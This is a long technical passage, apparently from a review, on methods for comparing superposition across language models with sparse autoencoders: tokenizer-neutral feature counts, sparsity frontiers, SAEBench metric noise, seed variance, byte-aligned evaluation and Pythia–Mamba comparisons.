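
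Another approach is to train the SAE on passages instead of tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the activation vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and gave each chunk a single set of latents. They compared this with token-level SAEs trained on the same text and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Both types had 65,536 latents and averaged 128 active latents per input. When the chunk-level SAE reconstructed the chunk's own average, a blinded judge classified 34.8% of its sampled latents as representing a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for the token-level BatchTopK SAE.

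Wang and colleagues also divided the entropy-based count, which uses the same formula as F, by the number of live latents in a sample. An SAE that predicted the average of a neighbouring chunk scored 32.5%, more than five times the score of the token-level BatchTopK SAE. The two SAEs differed in both unit and training target, so the unit alone may not explain the whole difference.

Chunk averages would need further changes to solve the problem for two tokenizers. Wang and colleagues set chunk lengths in tokens, so the same setting would cover different amounts of text in the two models. Averaging also dilutes brief features. A feature active on only one token in a 512-token chunk contributes 1/512 of its value to the average, and the SAE could easily fail to capture it.

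Measuring persistence without an SAE would help show how much repeated firing distorts a count. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) relates the correlation between activations at two positions to how much more often than chance those positions share features. To compare tokenizers, a researcher could use bytes to measure the distance between positions.

### What a tokenizer-neutral count would require

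Researchers face a similar problem when they compare prediction loss between models with different tokenizers. Instead of loss per token, many report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that this measure isn't neutral either. It equals

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

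To test it, they considered untrained models that give all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, so each token takes log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but reduces the tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the number of bits per byte was lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so an untrained model with that vocabulary would score better than the other untrained models.

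The number of active latents per byte is likewise the number per token multiplied by the number of tokens per byte, and there is no reason to expect changes in these two factors to cancel.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure of prediction can have three desirable properties at once if untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions. Two of the properties have a natural counterpart for feature counts:

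| Property of a prediction score | Counterpart for a feature count |
|---|---|
| Only the true distribution of text gets the best score | None, because a count has no best value |
| Models that give every text the same probability get the same score | Models that represent the same features of every text get the same count |
| Untrained models get the same score | Untrained models get the same count |

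Their proof relies on the first property, so a feature count with the other two could still exist, though finding one is difficult. In the passage example, distinct latents per passage meets the second requirement, but L0, activations per byte and F do not.

F can also fail the third. Suppose an untrained model's activations carry only the identity of the current token, and the SAE has one latent for each token, which fires with a value of 1 whenever that token appears. F is then the exponential of the entropy of the token frequencies. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, F is about 1,900 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and about 3,700 for one of 151,936. In a layer of width 768, F/m would be 2.5 and 4.8. The model with the larger vocabulary would seem to use almost twice as much superposition, even though neither model has been trained.

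A researcher could train an SAE on an untrained copy of each model and subtract its count from the trained model's count. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that, for prediction loss, subtracting the untrained score gives untrained models the same score but loses the second property. Subtracting counts has the same drawback, since two models with the same features after training would get different results if their untrained counts differed. Whether to subtract depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the trained models themselves or how much training changed their counts.

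Two measures can be strongly correlated across models largely because both vary with model size. An earlier study reported a correlation of 0.989 between bits per byte and another supposedly neutral loss, but its models differed in size as well as vocabulary, and larger models did better on both measures. After Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the average difference between sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057. Two superposition scores could similarly be correlated across models of very different widths but give different results for the effect of a tokenizer. Testing for this requires models of the same size with different tokenizers.

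### Models for a direct test

No published study appears to compare SAEs on byte-level and ordinary models, or on models that differ only in their tokenizer. However, *TokSuite* (2025) provides suitable models for such a comparison. Its fourteen language models have different tokenizers but the same architecture, and they start from the same initial values in most layers, including the same embeddings for tokens they share. One of them uses ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, as the results in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) show.

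The TokSuite models were trained on the same number of tokens, so not all on the same amount of text. *ByT5* (2021) points out that a byte-level model is trained on less text for a given number of tokens. It would get less than a quarter as much text as a model whose tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token. A difference in feature counts could therefore come from the amount of text rather than how the tokenizer splits it.

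TokEval, a set of models by Clara Meister that Schaeffer and Koyejo also use, avoids this problem. Its models all have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order. They still differ in other ways that depend on the tokenizer, including the number of training tokens (9.0 to 10.5 billion) and the number of parameters (0.98 to 1.60 billion). Researchers can hold either the number of tokens or the amount of text constant, but not both.

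*Byte Language Models* (2026) compares byte-level and ordinary transformers in a controlled way, but its byte models also have components that combine information from several neighbouring bytes. These components could produce a latent for a common letter sequence. The paper tests how removing them affects model quality, and an SAE study would need to test how removing them affects feature counts.

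## Matching dictionaries on a sparsity frontier

Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can fit their models unequally well, so the effective feature count F covers a different share of each model's activity. Comparing the models' sparsity frontiers, the curves of the best reconstruction reached at each L0 for a given model, layer and dictionary width, shows this difference. With a frontier for each model, a researcher can choose a point where the dictionaries are comparable and compute F there.

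### The procedure

For two models, the control has six steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model, one type of SAE and one rule for how long to train.
2. Train SAEs on both layers at several widths and several values of L0, and repeat some of them with other random seeds.
3. Measure the normalised error of each SAE, and the downstream loss when its reconstruction replaces the activation.
4. For each width, plot the lowest error reached against L0.
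5. Decide which quantities the two dictionaries should share, and interpolate between trained SAEs to find the point where they do.
6. Calculate F/m for both models at that point and at its neighbours.

Interpolation is necessary because trained SAEs rarely hit the target exactly. Gao and colleagues had this problem with SAE types whose L0 cannot be set directly, and joined the measured points with straight lines on logarithmic axes. Suppose two SAEs with 16,384 latents have errors of 0.24 at an L0 of 100 and 0.192 at an L0 of 200. On logarithmic axes, an error of 0.20 is 82% of the way from the first to the second, which gives an L0 of about 176. If F is 7,200 for the first SAE and 9,500 for the second, the same method gives an F of about 9,000. This count is an estimate, so it is worth training one more SAE at an L0 of 176 to check it.

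### Choosing what to leave unmatched

Dictionary width, L0 and fidelity can rarely all be equal. Take a small model with a layer width of 1,000 and a large one with a layer width of 2,000. In both, doubling the dictionary width reduces the error by 10%, and doubling L0 reduces it by 20%. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the error is 0.20 for the small model and 0.30 for the large one. The researcher can then match the large model's dictionary to the small one's in three ways, with invented values of F:

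| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Error | F | F/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 16,384 | 50 | 0.20 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Large model, same width and L0 | 16,384 | 50 | 0.30 | 6,000 | 3.0 |
| Large model, same width and error | 16,384 | 176 | 0.20 | 9,000 | 4.5 |
| Large model, same L0 and error | 236,000 | 50 | 0.20 | 24,000 | 12.0 |

Depending on the row, the large model appears to use less superposition than the small one, slightly more, or three times as much. Each row has a weakness. In the second, F leaves out more of the large model's activity. In the third, an L0 of 176 may be a worse choice for the large model than 50 is for the small one. In the fourth, the much wider dictionary has more room for feature splitting. Gao and colleagues made the kind of comparison in the fourth row when they found that larger models need more latents, but they compared dictionary widths, not F.

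Two models can match on width, L0 and error only at a width and L0 where their errors happen to be equal. If one model's error is higher at every width and L0, as here, they cannot match on all three. Anyone reporting F/m therefore has to state which quantity was left free and give its value for each model. The choice of free quantity matters less if the ranking is the same in all three comparisons.

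### What a fidelity score is measured against

Many studies report downstream loss as a fraction recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 100% means that using the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged.

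Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on this scale. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the later layers depend on. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 12.0. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is small next to the 10 caused by zeroing, but lowering the loss by that much often takes a large amount of compute.

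Dictionaries for two models can therefore have the same score but raise the loss by different amounts. If the second model also has a normal loss of 2.0 but zeroing raises it only to 7.0, a score of 98.2% corresponds to a loss of 2.09, half the increase in the first model. Zeroing one MLP also usually raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream, so the same increase in loss from a poor reconstruction gives a lower score for the MLP's output.

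Gao and colleagues prefer to express the damage as lost compute. This requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the model's family, which outside researchers often don't know. A simpler option is to report the increase in loss in bits per byte on the same text. The raw increase differs per token and per byte, while the fraction of loss recovered is the same in either unit because the conversion factor cancels.

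Normalised reconstruction error compares the SAE with always predicting the mean activation, so a few directions with very high variance can dominate it. In Evo1, the DNA model in which four principal components hold 99% of the variance, an SAE that captured only those four directions would have an error of about 0.01. Equal error also doesn't guarantee equal downstream loss. In GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had lower downstream loss than other types with the same error. The comparison should include both error and downstream loss, which adds a fourth quantity that may not match.

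### SAEBench as a common protocol

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used a shared protocol to train over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order. During training, they rescaled each layer's activations to a mean squared length of 1, which removes differences in scale that would otherwise change the effect of a sparsity penalty. SAE types trained with a penalty still missed some L0 targets.

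The protocol was built to compare SAE types, and using it to compare the two models would be less fair. The activations come from layer 12 of 26 in Gemma and layer 8 of 12 in Pythia, so the relative depths differ. The Pile is Pythia's pretraining corpus but not Gemma's. At the same dictionary width, Pythia has three times as many latents per dimension, since its layer width is 768 and Gemma's is 2,304. The closest pairs by expansion factor are one step apart in the series of dictionary widths, such as 65,536 latents for Gemma and 16,384 for Pythia, which give 28 and 21 per dimension. The training length was the same for every width, so the widest SAEs probably stopped further from convergence.

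SAEBench also scores each dictionary on eight metrics, and these often disagree with the frontier. Three of them need a short explanation:

- **Feature absorption.** A latent for a general property, such as "starts with S", fails to fire on some words because more specific latents have taken them over.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** A classifier has learned to use an unwanted cue, such as gender when predicting profession. The score measures how far zeroing a few latents removes that cue.
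- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Zeroing the latents for one class should damage the classifier for that class and leave the others intact.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types and ReLU SAEs ranked last. Between about 100 and 500, most types reconstructed almost equally well. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of L0, including absorption, SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs were the best at predicting a labelled property from a single latent when L0 was above 200.

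Widening the dictionary improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for every SAE type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most types also got worse at SCR. A researcher who widens the larger model's dictionary to match the smaller model's reconstruction error may therefore make its latents worse in other ways. Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well, in which case scores on these metrics depend on the model as well as the dictionary.

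Fidelity means little without L0, the number of latents active per token. A control that uses every principal component as a latent reconstructs the activations perfectly, but nearly all the components are active on every token.

### Noise in the scores

Some of this disagreement comes from the metrics themselves. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin scored one Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He then calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one evaluation each, before the gap is significant at the 95% level:

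| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger probing suite, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting firing from a written description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Standard probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score.

SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary made from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends using neither metric, which would leave three of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led. The audit did not cover absorption, so that part of SAEBench's case still depends on the original evidence.

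The remaining metrics rank dictionaries similarly only when the dictionaries are very different. Across four SAEs that differed in type or L0, the rankings by different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44. Across four variants of one type, the average was 0.08, so the metrics ranked them almost independently. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between these variants from training noise, and four of the seven were measures of reconstruction. This is a good argument for using the frontier, since researchers can at least measure it precisely, but it does not show that reconstruction is the right thing to match.

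In one control, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction into the reconstruction. The scores for probing and for written descriptions hardly changed, because both use only the latents' activations. F also uses only the activations, so the shuffled SAE would have the same F even though it no longer reconstructs anything useful. A value of F reported without a fidelity measurement can therefore come from a dictionary that does not describe the layer.

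### Different seeds, different latents

Chanin's five evaluations used one fixed dictionary, and training a new one adds another kind of variation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

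Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained from different seeds on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. For Pythia-160M and 32,768 latents, the overlap was 42%. Among nine Pythia SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries or higher k and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds.

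These trends complicate frontier matching because the large model needs either a wider dictionary or a higher L0 to reach the small model's error, and either change makes its latents less reproducible.

F can be stable even when the latents are not, because two seeds could divide the activations differently and still spread them just as evenly. The latents that fired most often in the Pythia dictionary also tended to be shared by all nine seeds, and these have a large influence on F. But many unshared latents also fired often, so the only way to know how much F varies is to train several SAEs with different seeds and measure it. Gemma Scope can't be used for this. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection.

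Chanin's formula for the smallest reliable gap also works for F/m. With three seeds per model, the smallest reliable gap is 2.27 times the standard deviation between seeds. Chanin gives 1.6, which applies only if the standard deviation is known exactly. If F/m varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap must be at least 0.68. In the example, the difference between 4.5 and 4.0 would then be too small to be reliable, while the difference between 12.0 and 4.0 would be far above the minimum.

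### Random dictionaries and untrained models

Repeating the training shows how much F varies, but a stable F could still say little about the features a model has learned. A control with a deliberately restricted dictionary tests this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. These are the results for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160:

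| Dictionary | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Decoder directions kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of random ones | 0.79 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.58 |

The second kind came close to full training on other tests too. For BatchTopK SAEs, written descriptions predicted when its latents fired with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

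The conclusion is fair for written descriptions and probing, but the near-random dictionary is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its random start. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises this to about 0.67, nearly enough to pass as a match in Paulo and Belrose's test. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and their explained variance is much lower. Learning therefore does improve reconstruction, although a score of 0.58 is possible with untrained directions.

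To compare superposition between models, a researcher can train an SAE with a frozen decoder on each one and recalculate F/m. If the gap is just as large, it can arise without learned directions, perhaps because one model's activations are spread over more dimensions. The frozen dictionaries won't reach the fidelity of the trained ones, so their settings should be matched separately.

The complementary control keeps the ordinary SAE and replaces the model with an untrained copy, which shows how much of F comes from the architecture and tokenizer. Interpretability scores need this control too. Heap and colleagues titled their 2025 paper, which Korznikov and colleagues cite, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. If they are right, a latent's interpretability is not enough to show that training produced it.

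### Description length as a price for width and sparsity

The frontier leaves open how many extra latents are worth one fewer active latent. *Interpretability as Compression* proposes judging SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations. In a simple version, each token requires a list of the k active latents and b bits for the value of each one:

bits per token = log₂ C(n, k) + k·b

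C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. With 32,768 latents, k = 50 and b = 8, the total is about 936 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active latent, or 50 bits. One more active latent adds about 17 bits, so doubling the dictionary adds about as many bits as raising k by three.

We can match models at equal error by choosing the dictionary for each that uses the fewest bits per token, without fixing n or L0 in advance. In the example, the large model has two dictionaries with an error of 0.20. The one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 176 uses about 2,800 bits per token, while the one with 236,000 latents and an L0 of 50 uses about 1,080. The small model's dictionary uses about 890. By this measure, the fourth row of the table describes the large model better than the third.

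An even wider dictionary would need fewer bits per token, because the example assumes that every doubling of the width reduces the error by the same percentage. In real SAEs, the error floor limits this saving. The dictionary itself must also be communicated. At 16 bits per number, 236,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions take 7.6 billion bits, which adds 15 bits per token over 500 million tokens but 755 over 10 million. The best width therefore depends on how much text the researcher assumes, as well as on b. Karvonen and colleagues explored a description-length measure for SAEBench, but it is not one of the eight metrics.

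The shortest description also doesn't have to use the model's own features. In the earlier example of an SAE with too low an L0, a latent for f₁ + f₂ replaced the latent for f₂, so the SAE needed one active latent instead of two to represent both features together. This shortens the description and lowers the error. Minimizing description length determines how much width to trade for sparsity, but it can still select the same wrong dictionary.

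### A finding that survived the sweeps

Some conclusions hold whichever dictionary a researcher picks. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether Gemma-3-27B activates the same latents for the same meaning in different languages. The paper used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. For each pair of sentences, it divided the number of latents active at the last token of both sentences by the number active at the last token of either.

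An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap was 0.73 after changing only the script of a Serbian sentence, 0.63 after rewording an English sentence, and 0.50 after switching between Serbian and Russian.

The main SAEs had 16,384 latents and an L0 of only 10 to 20, low enough to raise doubts about their features. Karne therefore repeated the analysis with other widths and L0 values and found the same pattern. It also appeared in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs had a different width and training recipe.

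The design helps to explain this. Every overlap except rewording has a baseline from the same dictionary, so a dictionary that inflates all overlaps raises both figures, and the main gap is threefold. The claim is also about an order within each model, so Karne did not need the value 0.39 to mean the same thing in Gemma and Llama. A direct comparison of F/m requires values that mean the same thing in both models.

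When Karne averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, the order stayed the same, but the overlaps no longer separated cleanly from their baselines. The sweeps of width and L0 tested only the overlap result, so the paper's second finding, that latents with labels describing their content often fail to fire on the same content in Serbian, needs a separate check.

The equivalent test for superposition is to calculate the gap in F/m between the models at every combination of width and L0, and check whether its sign changes. The example above would fail this test because the large model has a lower F/m in one row and a higher F/m in the other two.

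### When a good fit hides the wrong features

The most serious objection to frontier matching is that reconstruction can favour wrong features, as the toy experiments with too low an L0 showed. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs matched on dictionary size, L0 and explained variance can still differ widely in how many features they recover. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, ranging from very rare to common, with an average of 20 active at once. They tested four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct L0 target, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

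Using the same SAE type for both models does not remove the problem. TopK SAEs recovered about 3,200 features (99.9%) when every feature was equally common, but only about 1,400 when some were more common than others. The two sets of activations had the same number of features per dimension, and the SAEs had the same width and L0. Two language models whose feature frequencies differ could show a similar gap even if they had the same number of features per dimension.

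Reporting whole curves partly answers the objection. It prevents a researcher from choosing the one point that gives the desired ranking, and it shows where the ranking changes. But it can't show which points come from dictionaries with correct features. Every point below the true L0 may come from a dictionary that mixes features, yet the curve would still look smooth and could be similar across seeds.

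Comparing the curves therefore requires a second measurement that does not reward reconstruction. Sparse probing is the best candidate in Chanin's audit. On synthetic data, its score rose with the accuracy of the learned directions, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAE should have learned. But with 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can rule out some bad dictionaries along the two curves, but several that pass may still have the wrong features and different values of F.

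## Shared text and matched models

Even with good dictionaries, two models can differ in F/m because of the evaluation text, the tokenizer or the pretraining corpus. A researcher can use the same evaluation text for both models, but controlling for the tokenizer and corpus requires finding or training models that share them.

### Measuring both models on the same bytes

Shared evaluation text takes five steps:

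1. List the domains in advance, such as encyclopedia articles, fiction, Python code and news in several languages, and take the same number of bytes from each.
2. Give both models exactly the same passages, short enough to fit in both context windows.
3. Record the byte at which each token ends, and keep only the positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same byte.
4. Calculate F/m on these positions, for each domain and overall.
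5. Repeat the calculation on growing random subsets of passages, and plot F against the amount of text.

The second step can fail because some tokenizers lose characters. *TokSuite* points out that the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces, so T5 would not receive the same code as another model. Researchers can catch this by converting the tokens back into text and discarding passages that differ from the original.

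For the third step, take the sentence "The wall fell in 1989.", which is 22 bytes long. The tokenizers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both keep each word whole, together with any space before it. But Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes, while Qwen's splits off every digit:

| Token ends at byte | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The | The | Yes |
| 8 | wall | wall | Yes |
| 13 | fell | fell | Yes |
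| 16 | in | in | Yes |
| 17 | (space) | (space) | Yes |
| 18 | | 1 | No |
| 19 | | 9 | No |
| 20 | 198 | 8 | Yes |
| 21 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 22 | . | . | Yes |

Alignment keeps all eight of Llama's positions but drops two of Qwen's ten. At byte 20, both models have received the same text, but Qwen still has to combine three digits that Llama received as one token. Alignment therefore equalizes the text received so far, but not the computation still needed at that position.

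*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a similar rule. Its algorithm compares the text of the next token in each model. If the two differ, it adds tokens to the shorter side until they match, then keeps the activation at the last token of each side. In the example, it would keep the same positions except byte 17, because it skips tokens that contain only whitespace.

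The last step, plotting F against sample size, is necessary because a small sample misses rare latents. By a standard approximation, the estimated entropy for K active latents and A independent activations of equal size is too low by about (K − 1)/(2A). With 100,000 activations, F would be about 10% too low for a model with 20,000 active latents, but only 2.5% too low for one with 5,000, so a small sample would understate the difference between them. Activations within a passage are not independent, so a real sample needs to be larger than the formula gives. If one model's curve has levelled off and the other's is still rising, the gap will change with more text.

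### What alignment leaves out

Dropping positions can bias the comparison, because tokenizers disagree more often on numbers, code, rare words and some languages than on common English words. Suppose two models use equally many latents on prose, but the second uses three times as many as the first on code. Suppose also that all latents within a domain are equally active and that code makes up 20% of the positions. By the rule for splitting latents, the second model's F is 3^0.2 ≈ 1.25 times the first's. If alignment keeps 95% of the prose positions but only 50% of the code positions, the share of code falls to 12% and the ratio to 1.14, which removes nearly half of the difference between the models.

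Weighting the kept positions so that each domain regains its original share would restore the ratio of 1.25 in this example, but it cannot recover latents that fire only at dropped positions. In the sentence about the wall, the count would always miss a Qwen latent for the first digit of a year. Such losses could be common, since Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that over a third of the latents in one GPT-2 dictionary reconstruct common single tokens. The losses mostly affect the model whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces, so alignment tends to lower that model's count. Counting distinct latents per passage uses every position, so it is a useful check on the aligned result.

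Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their algorithm on 1,000 texts. It reached the end of 99.2% of them for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and 99.1% for another pair of models. These are percentages of texts, and the paper doesn't report how many positions the algorithm skipped within them. Most of the failures were chats, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks. When the algorithm fails, it discards the rest of the text. Comparing byte positions avoids these failures, because the pieces don't have to match as readable text.

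Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded activation vectors from the training loss if they were more than twice as long as the typical vector in their batch. Qwen's vectors were sometimes ten times the typical length, especially at the first token. A rule like this can remove more positions from one model than from another, so researchers should report how many each model loses.

### Text that only one model has seen

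Using identical text does not necessarily make a comparison neutral. If a passage was in only one model's pretraining data, that model may activate features for its source, its author or the lines that follow, while the other model processes it as new text. Prior exposure could raise F by activating additional latents, or lower it by concentrating the activation on a few. As the packing degree of the one-dimensional layer showed earlier, a score can depend on how often features are active even when the weights stay the same.

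Using text published after both developers collected their data avoids most memorized passages, but it does not remove familiarity with a domain, since new Python code still resembles old Python code. When both pretraining corpora are public, a researcher can measure F/m separately on passages from the first model's corpus, the second's, and neither. If each model has the higher F/m only on its own corpus, familiarity is a likely cause of the gap.

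### Pythia and Mamba

The problem mostly disappears when both models were trained on the same corpus. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares two such models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba is a state space model, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention. According to the paper, they use the same tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. Both also have layers 768 dimensions wide.

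Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the output of every layer of both models, then ran the same million tokens of OpenWebText through both. For each Pythia latent, they calculated the correlation of its activations with those of every Mamba latent and kept the highest value. This method needs activations from both models at the same token positions. Because the models share a tokenizer, their positions match without dropping any text.

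To see how much of the mismatch came from the architecture, they repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from another random seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original model:

| What the Pythia latents were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.74 |

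Changing only the SAEs produced most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Using a different model seed lowered the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by 0.02 more. Without the two baselines, the average correlation of 0.74 might have looked like evidence of a large difference between transformers and Mamba.

The drop of 0.02 may be slightly too small. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each Pythia latent had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only about 295,000 in the other Pythia model, and a search among more candidates tends to find a higher maximum. The drop could also be too large. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running summary one token later. If the same delay affects the layer outputs, a Mamba latent could represent the same thing as a Pythia latent but correlate poorly with it.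 Even with a shared tokenizer, the two models may therefore represent the same information at different tokens.

The average also depends on the kinds of latents in the dictionary. The best-matched latents usually fired on individual tokens, such as punctuation marks, while more complex ones mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The shared tokenizer probably made the simple latents easier to match, so two models could have a lower average just because their tokenizers differ.

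These results show which features the models share, not how many each model has. Every Pythia latent could have a match in Mamba even if Mamba had twice as many latents in use, because the search only looks for matches to Pythia's latents. Several Pythia latents could also match the same Mamba latent. Wang and colleagues also searched for Pythia matches to Mamba's latents and found somewhat higher correlations, which they attribute to Mamba having a larger proportion of simple latents.

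The same SAEs would still be a good starting point for comparing F/m. The layer width and dictionary width are equal, so the highest possible F/m is 32 in both models. Counts per token and per byte would also rank the models in the same order. The paper doesn't report the SAEs' L0 or reconstruction error, so a researcher would have to measure these first. Besides their architecture, the models differ in size, because Pythia's separate input and output matrices give it about 30 million more parameters. The paper also doesn't report whether the models saw the documents in the same order.

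Pairing layers by relative depth seems to handle the difference in depth between Pythia and Mamba. The best match for a latent from layer l of Pythia was usually near layer 2l of Mamba. This pattern was less exact near the input, where Mamba's first seven layers mostly corresponded to Pythia's first three.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, a third architecture, and got slightly lower correlations. Differences in how well the SAEs trained could also explain this result, so they do not conclude that RWKV is less similar to a transformer than Mamba is. The same caution would apply to a small gap in F/m.

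### What the Pythia size series controls

The Pythia models also allow comparisons within one architecture. As *Learning to Read Out* notes, all sizes use the same tokenizer and saw the same data in the same order, and each has 154 public checkpoints. This removes the confounds from tokenizer and corpus. Width and depth usually change together, but some pairs separate them:

| Model | Layers | Layer width |
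|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same depth but different widths, as do Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width but different depths. Comparing these pairs separates the effects of width and depth better than a trend across all the sizes.

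The models in the series still differ in more than size. The larger ones generally trained with lower learning rates. All sizes saw the same number of tokens, so the largest models had the fewest tokens per parameter and may have been further from convergence. Researchers can use the public checkpoints to check whether F/m was still changing late in training. They also still have to decide how to set dictionary width and L0 for layers of different widths.

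### One dictionary for several models

Separately trained dictionaries can divide similar activations in different ways. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several models, or to several checkpoints of one model. Each latent has a separate direction in each model or checkpoint but keeps the same index, so a researcher can follow it across them without matching separate sets of latents.

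*Learning to Read Out* fitted such a dictionary to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. It used the rows of the output matrix instead of activations, so it needed no evaluation text. Every token in the vocabulary had one set of latent values for all checkpoints, but a latent could switch off at a checkpoint where its contribution was too small. The study compared this dictionary with 32 separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, each also with 8,192 latents:

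| | Joint dictionary | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents active per token row | 1.9–3.5% | 11–14% |
| Average active latents | About 204 | 925–1,150 |
| Parameters in total | 403 million | 403 million |
| Training | 300 epochs | 100 epochs |

The joint dictionary's explained variance stayed within 0.1 of the separate SAEs' at every checkpoint, but the separate SAEs had about five times as many active latents for the same weights. Some of this difference could come from the longer training. The SAEs also had the same penalty coefficient but different L0s, so the comparison doesn't show how well a separate SAE would do with only 204 active latents.

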